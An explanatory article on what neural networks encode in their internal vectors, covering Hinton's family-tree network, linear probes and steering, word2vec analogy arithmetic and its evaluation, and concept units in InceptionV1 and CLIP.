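# What deep neural networks encode in their internal vectors, and why researchers compare it to intuition

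## What a distributed representation is and how a network learns one

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, each of which holds one number at a time and passes it on to other units. A "deep" network has several layers of units between its input and output. Programmers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs are right. The network learns to turn a photograph into the word "cat" or a chess position into a move without anyone writing down the rules for doing so.

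Between its input and output, a neural network computes only lists of unlabeled numbers, one number per unit. A property of the input, such as the country a person comes from, usually appears as a pattern over many units, and the same units help to encode many other properties. Researchers call this a distributed representation. To find out what a network has learned, they have to work out what these patterns encode and how changing them affects the output. Some also compare these representations to human intuition, because the network reaches its answer in a single pass, without steps that anyone could state.

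### Units, weights and layers

Input units receive the data, output units hold the result, and all the units in between count as hidden, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*. Each connection has a weight, a number that may be positive or negative. A unit computes its own value in two steps, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out in the form that most introductions still follow. It first adds up the values y of the units below it, each multiplied by the weight on its connection:

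x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

It then squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 4 gives about 0.98, and a total of −4 gives about 0.02. Later networks mostly use other squeezing functions, but they still compute a weighted sum.

A layer's activation vector is the ordered list of its units' values. A layer of six units gives six numbers, which specify a point in six-dimensional space, so researchers speak of distances and directions. In a forward pass, the program sets the input units and then computes each layer in turn until it reaches the output. It does this once for each input, without going back.

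Training starts from small random weights. For each example the program compares the outputs y with the desired outputs d and adds up the squared differences:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

For every weight it then works out how E would change if that weight grew slightly. Rumelhart and colleagues' procedure, back-propagation, finds all these rates of change by working backwards from the output layer, at about the cost of another forward pass. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

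Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w

Here ε sets the size of the step. Repeating this step many times is called gradient descent. The examples specify only the inputs and the desired outputs, not what the hidden units should encode. The hidden units end up encoding what they do because it helped reduce the error. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that they did not think brains learn this way.

### Local and distributed codes

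The simplest way to represent things in a network is a local code, which gives each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart acknowledge in *Distributed Representations* that a local code is easy to build and understand because the wiring mirrors the knowledge. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* illustrates the trouble with this scheme using a big yellow Volkswagen. The network must either already have a unit for that exact combination, along with one for every other combination it might meet, or create one on the spot. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

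A distributed code can also use fewer units than a local one, which most people don't expect. Suppose a network has to record where a single dot lies on a square board of 30 by 30 small cells. A local code needs 900 units, one per cell. A grid of larger cells, each three times as wide and three times as high, needs only 100 units but locates the dot only roughly. Suppose we add two more grids of large cells, one shifted right and up by one small cell and the other by two. The dot then switches on one unit in each grid, and the three corresponding large cells overlap in exactly one small cell. So 300 units (342, counting the extra cells where the shifted grids overhang the edge) locate the dot as precisely as 900 did, even though each unit covers a larger area.

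The saving grows with the number of dimensions. On a line of 30 cells the method saves no units, since three shifted rows of 10 large cells also use 30. In a cube of 30 × 30 × 30 cells it replaces 27,000 units with about 3,000.

Hinton and colleagues derive the general rule by scattering n circular zones of radius r at random over a plane, with one unit for each zone. Slide a dot along a straight line, and its code changes each time it crosses the edge of a zone. The number of different codes along the line therefore grows with the number of zones that the line cuts. The line cuts a zone when the zone's centre lies within r of it, and the number of such centres is proportional both to n and to r. In a space of k dimensions the accuracy a follows

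a ∝ n · rᵏ⁻¹

It takes six numbers to describe the position, orientation and stopping point of an edge in three-dimensional space. In a scheme called coarse coding, each unit responds to any edge whose six numbers fall within its zone, and doubling the radius of the zones makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate without adding units.

Coarse coding locates a single dot more accurately, but it makes several dots harder to tell apart. If two dots lie close together, they activate overlapping sets of units, and the pattern no longer determines where each one is. Because nearby dots share most of their active units, they also have similar effects further up the network. Hinton and colleagues conclude that the scheme suits tasks in which the right response to a point is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. This is nearly always true of positions in space at a fine enough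 scale.

People and words have no such ready-made neighbourhoods, but the same argument applies if each unit stands for a set of items instead of a zone. The network then picks out an item as the overlap of all the sets whose units are active. A set is more useful if membership in it tells you something about membership in other sets, because a connection weight can then capture that implication. In early work, experimenters mostly chose suitable patterns by hand, but a small network from 1986 showed that training could choose them.

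### The family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, drew up two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relations connect the people: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The trees contain 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt …". Given a person and a relation, the network had to name whoever completed the fact.

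The input is a local code for the first person and the relation, with one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relations. Hinton chose this code because it makes every pair of people equally similar, so it contains no information about which people belong together. The 24 person units feed a group of 6 hidden units, and the 12 relation units feed another 6. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of 6, which feeds 24 output units, again one per person. Because information about the 24 people has to pass through only six units, the network cannot keep a separate unit for each person and must represent several people with the same units.

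Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, in 1,500 sweeps through the whole set, after which it got all 100 right, with every correct output above 0.8 and every other output below 0.2. He then tested it on the 4 facts he had held back. He ran the experiment twice, starting from different random weights, and the network got all 4 right in one run and 3 in the other. (The better-known paper by Rumelhart and colleagues describes a single network and reports only that it got all four right.) An answer passed only if the right output unit rose above 0.5 and all the others stayed below, so guessing would rarely succeed. Counting which people occur together would also fail, because in the training facts the first person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one.

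The six hidden units that encode a person are easy to inspect. Only one person's input unit is active at a time, so the value of each hidden unit depends on a single weight plus a constant. The six weights leading out of Colin's input unit therefore amount to a description of Colin. Hinton charted all of these weights, with each English person directly above their Italian counterpart, and three patterns stood out. Unit 1 separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. Unit 6 split each family into its two branches. None of these properties appears in the input or the desired output. The network learned them because they make the facts easy to state. For example, a person's aunts are always one generation up and of the same nationality.

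No person unit encodes sex, a property that any human would mention. Hinton attributes this to the relation, which already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt is female whoever has her, so knowing the sex of the first person doesn't help. One of the six relation units does little except predict the sex of the answer. The hidden units encode what is useful for the task, which may not be the categories a person would list first.

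The network makes inferences by combining such units. Hinton describes how a unit in a middle layer might become active when the first person is old and the relation links people of the same age, such as "has husband", and then push the output towards old people. He calls this a micro-inference. Because one such unit applies to many facts, it also applies to facts that were not in the training data.

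The network's behaviour on the test facts suggests this sharing. In all four test cases, the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family. This would be expected if an English person and their Italian counterpart have nearly the same vector, and unlikely otherwise.

The evidence is limited because the network was tested on only four facts, after training on the other 96 per cent. It generalised poorly when many more facts were missing. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, later reported a different method that did better on family relationships than any published before it. The labels "nationality" and "generation" are also the experimenter's interpretation of a chart. Hinton suggested that, rather than assert that a unit means "old", one can list the people for whom it is active. This avoids the question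 of whether the network really understands what old means.

### Why similar vectors generalise

Two operations on vectors are needed from here on. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them place by place and adds up the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

The total that each unit receives from the layer below is itself a dot product, between the activation vector and the unit's weights. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, where the length |u| is the square root of u · u:

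cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a local code, any two different things have a cosine similarity of 0, so by this measure all people were equally similar in Hinton's input.

Now take an example from Hinton and colleagues: someone learns that chimpanzees like onions. Most people would then raise their estimate that gorillas like onions too. Let a chimpanzee be the vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), a gorilla (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and a teapot (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and suppose that one unit in the next layer stands for "likes onions". Under gradient descent, each weight into that unit changes in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. A training step on the chimpanzee therefore raises the first three weights by equal amounts and leaves the others alone. The total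 for any other thing then rises in proportion to its dot product with the chimpanzee's vector. That dot product is 3 for the chimpanzee itself, 2 for the gorilla and 0 for the teapot. The gorilla's total rises two thirds as far as the chimpanzee's, although nobody has told the network anything about gorillas. (This treats the vectors as fixed. In a full network they shift during training as well, and the similarities shift with them.)

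If the network next learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training lowers the two weights that all apes share, while the third weight, specific to chimpanzees, stays up. The network now treats the taste for onions as specific to chimpanzees, and no part of the program had to decide whether the original fact was about apes in general. In a local code, learning the original fact would have changed the connections of the chimpanzee unit but not those of the gorilla unit, so the designer would need an extra mechanism to extend the fact to other apes. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton make the same point with days of the week in *Deep Learning for AI*, their lecture for the 2018 Turing Award. If Tuesday and Thursday have very similar vectors, they have very similar effects on everything the network computes from them. They consider this automatic generalisation the main advantage of representing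 concepts as vectors.

A distributed representation also makes concepts graded. With a local code, a designer must decide when a new concept has arrived and find a free unit for it. In a distributed code, a pattern can gradually split into two closely related ones as the weights change, so concepts become "much less discrete in character", as Hinton and colleagues put it. In the family-tree network, for example, unit 2 is neither on nor off for the middle generation. Philosophers have long had trouble defining categories by strict conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of defining a tiger as a large black and orange feline, which wrongly excludes albino tigers. A network doesn't need such a definition. It can give an albino tiger a vector near those of other tigers, and then apply most of what it has learned about them to the albino tiger.

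A network that generalises by resemblance will also make mistakes where similar things need different treatment. In the 1980s, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs. Partway through training, when regular verbs had become common in its examples, it produced "broked" for "break". More training removed the error, and children go through a similar phase. But the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince pointed out that the model also did badly on some regular verbs it had not seen in training, and took this as a sign that networks of this kind match patterns without mastering rules. Researchers still dispute whether that is a basic failing of such networks or a fault of one early model.

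### Probes and interventions

With six hidden units and a chart of their weights, Hinton could look for patterns by eye. In a layer of several thousand units that is hopeless, and a cosine similarity is no substitute: it may show that two things are alike without showing in what respect. The standard tool is a probe. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activation vector h at one layer each time, and labels each input with the property of interest, say, whether it contains a past-tense verb. Then the researcher trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. In its simplest form, the linear probe, it computes

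p = σ(v · h + c)

where p is the estimated probability that the property is present, σ is the same squeezing function as above, and training sets the direction v and the constant c. The network itself does not change. If the probe does well on inputs that it was not trained on, the property is readable in that layer along the direction v.

High accuracy alone does not show that a network has learned the property being probed. In the family-tree network, each person has a separate input unit. A probe on the input layer can identify everyone whose name begins with C if v has a positive number for Christopher, Christine, Charles, Colin and Charlotte and a negative number for everyone else. The probe is right for all 24 people, but it would do equally well with labels assigned by tossing a coin. It has memorised a list, and the network supplies only a different vector for each person. Testing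 the probe on people left out of its training would expose this. The test is less reliable for text, because the same common words appear in both the training and test sentences.

So a probe's accuracy needs a baseline. One option is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels, such as a random label for each word. If it learns those almost as well, its success on the real property is better evidence of what the probe can learn than of what the network encodes. Another control uses an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. Random layers scramble the input but rarely destroy the information in it, and a probe can often undo part of the scrambling. If a probe reaches 90 per cent accuracy on the trained network and 85 per cent on the untrained one, most of what it reads was available before training,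 and only the gap is evidence about what the network learned.

A linear probe can also miss information that is present in another form, so its failure does not show that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the claim that networks encode features as directions, cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than comparable linear probes did.

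Even a well-controlled probe leaves open the most important question, which is whether the network uses the property the probe finds. The initial letter of a name can be read perfectly from the family-tree network's input, but the network has no reason to use it, because none of the 104 facts depends on it. Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims that they think researchers often conflate. The claim of representation formation, which concerns the step from input to vector, is that a linear readout of the vector at a given layer recovers the property with an error below a stated tolerance. The claim of representation use, which concerns the step from vector to output, is that changing the property in the vector causes the corresponding change in what the network does. Probes provide evidence about formation but cannot establish use, because they don't test the computation that follows the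 vector.

For that a researcher has to intervene. The simplest intervention adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector in the middle of a forward pass and then lets the remaining layers run as usual:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. Researchers call this steering when they use it to change the output in a chosen way. Other interventions replace part of the vector with the corresponding part from a different input. In each case the researcher should predict how the output will change before intervening, then check the output. Checking the probe again tests nothing, because the push changes its reading v · h by α|v|² whatever the network does with the vector. It also helps to compare the result with a push of the same length in a random direction, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb the network and change its answers.

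Hinton's paper reports no intervention. One would involve feeding in Colin and "has aunt", switching unit 1 from its English value to its Italian one, and checking whether the output moves from Colin's aunts to Alfonso's. Hinton did have weaker evidence that the network used the unit. During training he shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each step, so a weight could stay large only if error corrections kept restoring it. A large weight at the end was therefore one that helped produce right answers. The weights into the nationality unit were large, so the network probably used it.

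Lee and colleagues ask that any claim of this sort name the network, the layer, the property and the set of inputs, because changing any of these can change the result. A property may be readable as a direction in the middle layers but not in the last layer, or in one model but not in its successor. A result about gender in word pairs such as "king" and "queen" may not hold for gender in whole sentences about nurses.

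## Word vectors and the arithmetic of analogies

Hinton's family-tree network learned vectors for 24 people from 100 facts he wrote by hand. Word2vec, a program Google researchers released in 2013, learns vectors for a million words or more from ordinary text. Its vectors became famous because arithmetic on them can solve analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". This works less often than the example suggests, and the usual scoring method inflates the results. But some of the regularity still appears in stricter tests, and researchers can now derive much of it from counts of which words occur near each other.

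### Predicting the neighbours

A hidden layer took up most of the computing time in earlier language networks. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, removed it so that they could train on far more text. The resulting model is little more than a table with one vector per word, called an embedding, which is usually a few hundred numbers long. One version of the model predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, and the other, called skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word.

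Take the sentence "the old king left his throne" and a window of two words on each side. When "king" is the centre word, skip-gram should give high probability to "the", "old", "left" and "his". Each word has two vectors, v for when it is the centre word and u for when it is a neighbour. The probability of neighbour c given centre word w is

p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σₓ exp(uₓ · v_w)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes every training step expensive. In a second paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) switched to an easier task, which is to tell real neighbours from words drawn at random. For each real pair the program draws k noise words n₁ … n_k and adjusts the vectors to increase

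log σ(u_c · v_w) + Σᵢ log σ(−u_nᵢ · v_w)

where σ is the squeezing function from the previous section. They call this negative sampling, and found that 2 to 5 noise words per pair are enough for large datasets. Each training step adds ε(1 − σ(u_c · v_w)) times the real neighbour's vector to v_w, and subtracts ε σ(u_n · v_w) times the vector of each noise word. The step is therefore large when the current vectors get the pair wrong and small when they already get it right.

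The program skips most occurrences of very common words, such as "the". Nearly every word occurs near "the", so seeing "France" near it is uninformative, unlike seeing "France" near "Paris". If a word makes up 5 per cent of the text, the program, at its usual setting, skips nearly 99 per cent of its occurrences.

"King" and "queen" end up with similar vectors because they appear near many of the same words, and training adjusts each word's vector according to the words around it. This happens even though the training text contains no definition of either word.

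We can work out where training would settle if each pair of words could reach its own best value. Let N(w,c) be the number of times c occurs as a neighbour of w, N(w) the number of all neighbours of w, and P(c) the probability of drawing c as noise. Write x for u_c · v_w. The total contribution of this pair to the objective is

N(w,c) log σ(x) + k N(w) P(c) log σ(−x)

Setting the rate of change with x to zero gives

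x = log [ N(w,c) / (N(w) P(c)) ] − log k

If the program draws noise words in proportion to how common they are, the first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words:

PMI(w,c) = log [ P(w,c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. It is 0 if they meet exactly as often as chance predicts, about 1.4 if they meet four times as often, and negative if they avoid each other. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg made this connection in 2014, in work that *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) calls foundational. Skip-gram never builds a table of PMI values, yet it learns two sets of vectors whose dot products approximate one, up to the constant log k. In mathematical terms, it implicitly factorises the PMI matrix. The match can only be approximate, since a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce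 a table with a million columns. (Mikolov and colleagues also got better results by drawing common words as noise somewhat less often than their frequency would imply, which changes P(c) a little.)

GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning introduced in 2014, also learns only from how often pairs of words occur together, and its vectors behave much like those of word2vec.

### King, man and woman with invented numbers

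To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", the standard procedure computes

t = v_king − v_man + v_woman

and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to t. The vectors below are invented and have three numbers each.

| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with t | Cosine with "king" |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (6, 2, 1) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| queen | (6, −2, 1) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
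| woman | (1, 2, 4) | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| prince | (4, 4, 0) | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| man | (1, 3, 1) | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| apple | (−2, 1, 2) | −0.14 | −0.42 |

Here t = (6 − 1 + 1, 2 − 3 + 2, 1 − 1 + 4) = (6, 1, 4). The word nearest to t is "king" itself. Mikolov and colleagues discard the three words of the question before searching, which makes "queen" the nearest remaining word. The arithmetic does affect the answer in this example, because the remaining word nearest to "king" is "prince".

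The step from "man" to "woman" lowers the second number by 1, while the step from "king" to "queen" lowers it by 4. Adding the man-to-woman step to "king" therefore goes only a quarter of the way to "queen" and otherwise moves in a different direction. Real word vectors have much the same problem.

### Which relations succeed

The first word2vec paper introduced a test of 19,544 analogy questions in 14 categories, from capitals and currencies to plurals and past tenses. Only exact matches count, so synonyms are marked wrong. The best model, which used 1,000 numbers per word and was trained on six billion words of news text, got 65.6 per cent right. Mikolov and colleagues also printed sample answers from a smaller model. It correctly gave Rome for Italy and "colder" for "cold", but it gave "plutonium" for uranium's chemical symbol and matched France with tapas. Given the pair Microsoft and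 Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, it matched Google with Yahoo.

A model's score depends heavily on the choice of test. Lee and colleagues contrast the 75 per cent reported for GloVe on one analogy test with a result below 30 per cent on BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set. The older test contains 5,030 questions about capital cities, a quarter of the total, and only 506 about gender. BATS has forty relations with fifty word pairs each, in four broad groups. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, give the accuracy for each group, in per cent:

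| Relations in BATS | word2vec | word2vec, question words allowed | GloVe | GloVe, question words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (plurals, verb forms) | 68.6 | 9.9 | 64.5 | 22.4 |
| Word formation (prefixes, suffixes) | 15.8 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| Facts about the world (capitals, animal sounds) | 19.8 | 20.3 | 28.1 | 12.2 |
| Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0.8 |

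GloVe's four scores under the standard rule average 29 per cent, but its scores for grammatical endings differ greatly from the rest. Accuracy also varies within these groups. Linzen's *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) found accuracies from 13 to 90 per cent across the categories of the older test. Accuracy was high for capitals and comparatives but low for currencies and for turning adjectives into adverbs. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the method gets worse as the related words become less similar to each other.

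The arithmetic may contribute little to finding the answer, since the method works best when the answer already lies close to one of the question words.

### The rule against repeating a question word

Linzen tested this by allowing the question words as answers. The nearest word was then the one the step had been added to ("king" in the example above) in 93 per cent of cases, and the partner word ("woman") in another 5 per cent. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, ran the same check on the widely used Google News vectors, and accuracy on the original test fell from 74 to 21 per cent. The size of the drop varies with the vectors and the test, but in both studies most of the correct answers depended on excluding the question words.

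In one row of the table, facts about the world, word2vec goes against the trend and does slightly better when words from the question are allowed as answers. This is probably because BATS includes relations such as country and language, or thing and colour, where two pairs can share an answer. The standard rule makes those questions impossible to get right because it excludes the shared answer.

Linzen also tried answering without the arithmetic. Naming the nearest neighbour of the third word solved 70 per cent of the plural questions, and taking the step in the opposite direction still solved 45 per cent. "Bananas" is so close to "banana" that, once the rule has excluded "banana", it remains the nearest word after a small step in almost any direction. Across all categories, the full method averaged 60 per cent and the nearest neighbour alone 24 per cent, so the step does help, but the benefit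 is much smaller than the headline accuracy.

Another reason for caution is that accuracy fell when the questions were reversed. Going from a US city to its state succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and going from state to city 17 per cent, although the step is the same apart from its sign. Many cities belong to one state, so no single step leads back. But accuracy also fell, from 90 to 53 per cent, for the best-known capitals, where countries and capitals match one to one.

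The rule that an answer cannot repeat a word from the question has also distorted claims about prejudice in word vectors. People often quote "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as evidence that the vectors contain a gender stereotype, but the rule prevents the standard program from answering "doctor". When Nissim and colleagues lifted the rule, "doctor" came first. They also describe a study of racial bias in which the researchers accidentally ran a query backwards. The query gave the opposite pairing, but the researchers still found the stereotype they were looking for by searching further down the list of answers. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors absorb human biases, and cite other methods that show it, but they object to measuring those biases with analogies.

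The starting word is often the closest match because the two steps in an analogy tend to point in different directions. If all word vectors have the same length, "queen" is a closer match than "king" only if the step from "man" to "woman" covers more than half the distance from "king" to "queen", measured along the line between them. If the two steps are also equally long, the cosine between them must be above 0.5. Fournier and colleagues measured this cosine for word2vec on BATS and found averages of 0.30 for inflections, 0.20 for facts about the world, 0.16 for word formation and 0.03 for word meaning.

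Those averages are low but mostly well above zero, so each relation could still have a shared direction. The averages could also come from where the words lie. Country names are in one region of the space and capital cities in another, so any step from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, even one from France to Beijing. To separate the two explanations, Fournier and colleagues kept the first words of each relation, shuffled the second words, and measured how often two correct steps are more parallel than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means that correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means that correct steps are always more parallel. This test does not search for a nearest word, so it needs no rule about question words.

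Word2vec scored 0.85 for inflections, 0.68 for word formation, 0.56 for facts about the world and 0.54 for word meaning. Its vectors encode many grammatical relations as directions. For facts about the world, most of the apparent direction leads from one class of words to another, such as from countries to capitals, and doesn't identify the right member of the second class. Adding the country-to-capital direction to the vector for France gives Paris largely because the two words' vectors were already close.

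### How ratios become differences

Some of the arithmetic, then, is real, which is odd for a program that only predicts neighbours. The explanation starts from ratios. Suppose that "his" occurs four times as often near "man" as near "woman", and also four times as often near "king" as near "queen". "Throne" is rare near "man" and common near "king", but it may be about as common near "man" as near "woman", and about as common near "king" as near "queen". Now suppose that the ratios match in this way for every word x in the vocabulary:

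p(x | king) / p(x | queen) = p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences:

PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen) = PMI(x, man) − PMI(x, woman)

If the dot products reproduce the PMI values, up to the constant that cancels here, then for every x

uₓ · (v_king − v_queen − v_man + v_woman) = 0

If the neighbour vectors uₓ span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them. The bracket must then be zero, so v_king − v_man + v_woman = v_queen.

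The same logarithm explains why addition often works. Mikolov and colleagues found that adding the vectors for "Vietnam" and "capital" gives a vector close to the one for "Hanoi". Adding two word vectors multiplies their probabilities for each neighbouring word, so the sum favours words that are likely to appear near both.

Real text satisfies the ratio condition only roughly. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) derives explicit terms for the error, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) gives exact conditions for an analogy to hold. One condition is that PMI(a,b) + log p(a,b) must be the same for every pair in the relation, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". These results don't explain why language comes close to meeting the conditions.

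Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose that a word's attributes independently affect which words appear near it. In their model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not. The chance that two words occur together is the product of one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute. They prove that when word vectors are built from these logarithms, each is a fixed vector plus or minus one vector per attribute. Changing "masculine" to "feminine" then adds the same vector to every word, and all the analogies hold exactly. Without the logarithm, products of attributes get mixed into the vectors and the analogies deteriorate. Using the logarithm also gave better results in a test on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

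The model also accounts for a surprising experimental result. In 2020 Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed from the training text the direct pairings that make up a relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", and the analogy still worked. A model with 8 attributes has 256 words and a table of 65,536 entries, and removing the direct pairs for one attribute changes only 256 of those entries. The information about gender is spread over how each word occurs with all the others. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the removal on Wikipedia counts and found little loss.

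Their model is a strong simplification, as they acknowledge. A word like "bank" has several meanings but only one vector. Some attributes apply only to words that have certain other attributes. And a relation between particular things, such as a company and its chief executive, need not be an attribute with a constant effect on context.

The theory does not need the attributes to be yes-or-no. Earlier work by Karkada and co-workers had shown that word2vec-like training picks out the strongest patterns in a table close to the PMI matrix. Each number in a word's vector gives its place in one such pattern, scaled by the strength of the pattern. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, apply this to the months. How often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year,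 whichever months they are. They prove that the strongest patterns must then be waves. If x is a month's position on a scale that runs once round the year from −1 to 1, its vector has the form

(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

The first two numbers place the months on a circle. Historical years don't repeat, so they form a bent line. A linear probe can still recover the year from that line, and it is more precise when it uses more waves. The predicted shapes matched those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of large language models. The circle of months remained even when the researchers deleted every sentence containing two months, because the time of year also affects how months occur with many other words.

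### Common and rare pairs in language models

A large language model has many layers and computes a new vector for each word in its context, so theorems about word2vec don't automatically apply to it. Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for linear relations in two such models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the study found them between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not between words that seldom do, such as a company and its chief executive. Word2vec had also made an error on the company relation when it gave "Yahoo" as Google's chief executive.

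The account from word counts would predict roughly this result. When two words rarely meet, their PMI is based on only a few sentences, and the ratios are too noisy to be consistent from one pair to the next. The result supports the weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode some features as directions, but not the strong one, that they encode all features this way. The models may still know the rarer facts. For example, a model may be able to name a company's chief executive without having one direction that leads from every company to its chief executive.

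## Concepts in CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text

CLIP, a network that OpenAI announced in January 2021, learns from pictures and their captions, whereas word2vec learns only from text. CLIP maps pictures and text to vectors in the same space, so the vector for a photograph of a dog is close to the vector for the words "a photo of a dog". Some units in CLIP respond to a particular person or theme whether it appears in a photograph, a drawing or a written name. Researchers named these units after concepts, but the names fit the units' strongest responses much better than their weaker ones. A word on a scrap of paper in a picture can also change how CLIP labels the picture.

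### From edges to curves

Before CLIP, researchers had searched InceptionV1, a Google network that sorts photographs into categories, for units that detect recognisable features. Each unit (usually called a neuron) in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a small patch of pixels, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the picture. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, so its units cover larger patches and can respond to combinations of those outputs. The first five layers include units that detect curves, circles, spirals, eyes and, crudely, very small heads, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed's summary of a survey by Chris Olah and others at OpenAI.

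In *Zoom in*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that readable circuits of weights connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Other researchers doubted that single units mean anything. Curves were a good test case because a computer can draw as many as an experiment needs.

One layer of InceptionV1 has ten units that each seem to respond most to curves at a particular angle. To test this, the OpenAI group used feature visualisation, which starts from a picture of noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise one unit's value. The result was always a curve, even when they set the procedure to favour varied images. One researcher then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the unit's values, and the photographs with the highest values mostly contained curves. Many of them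 also showed clocks, so the unit might have been detecting clocks. Drawings ruled this out, because a plain drawn curve raised the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average. As a curve rotated, one unit became inactive and the next became active. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the curve-detecting algorithm from the weights and rebuilt it as a network of their own.

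The label "curve detector" is less accurate when a unit's value is low. The unit that the group studied most closely is active about 11 per cent of the time, usually weakly, and in most of the weak cases the person sorting the photographs saw no curve. Weighted by the unit's value, clear and imperfect curves make up 55 per cent of its output. The ten units also miss some angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes more curve detectors that fill such gaps. Researchers had missed them when studying single units and found them only with a sparse autoencoder, a second network used to detect features spread over many units.

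### One space for pictures and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet to train CLIP (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. They then switched to an easier task, picking out which caption in a large set belongs to a given picture.

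CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each training step takes 32,768 pairs. The first network turns picture i into a vector Iᵢ and the second turns caption j into a vector Tⱼ, both scaled to length 1, so that their dot product is their cosine similarity. The probability that caption j belongs to picture i is

p(j | i) = exp(β Iᵢ · Tⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β Iᵢ · Tₖ)

where β is a scaling number that the program also learns. Training raises the probability of the right caption for each picture and, by the same formula with the roles exchanged, of the right picture for each caption. This is nearly the skip-gram formula, with pictures in place of centre words and captions in place of their neighbours. It pulls matching vectors together and pushes the others apart.

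To classify a photograph, the user writes out the possible labels, for example "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the label whose vector has the highest cosine with the photograph's. A small difference in angle can produce a confident answer. Suppose the cosines are 0.30 for "dog", 0.25 for "cat" and 0.20 for "car". When they are scaled by β = 100, the highest value Radford and colleagues allowed, "dog" gets a probability of 99.3 per cent. At the starting value of about 14, it would get only 58 per cent.

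CLIP classified 76.2 per cent of the photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. This matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs that CLIP did not use. CLIP's accuracy also depends on how the labels are worded. "Boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete, so adding "a type of pet" to the label helps CLIP match it to pictures of the dog.

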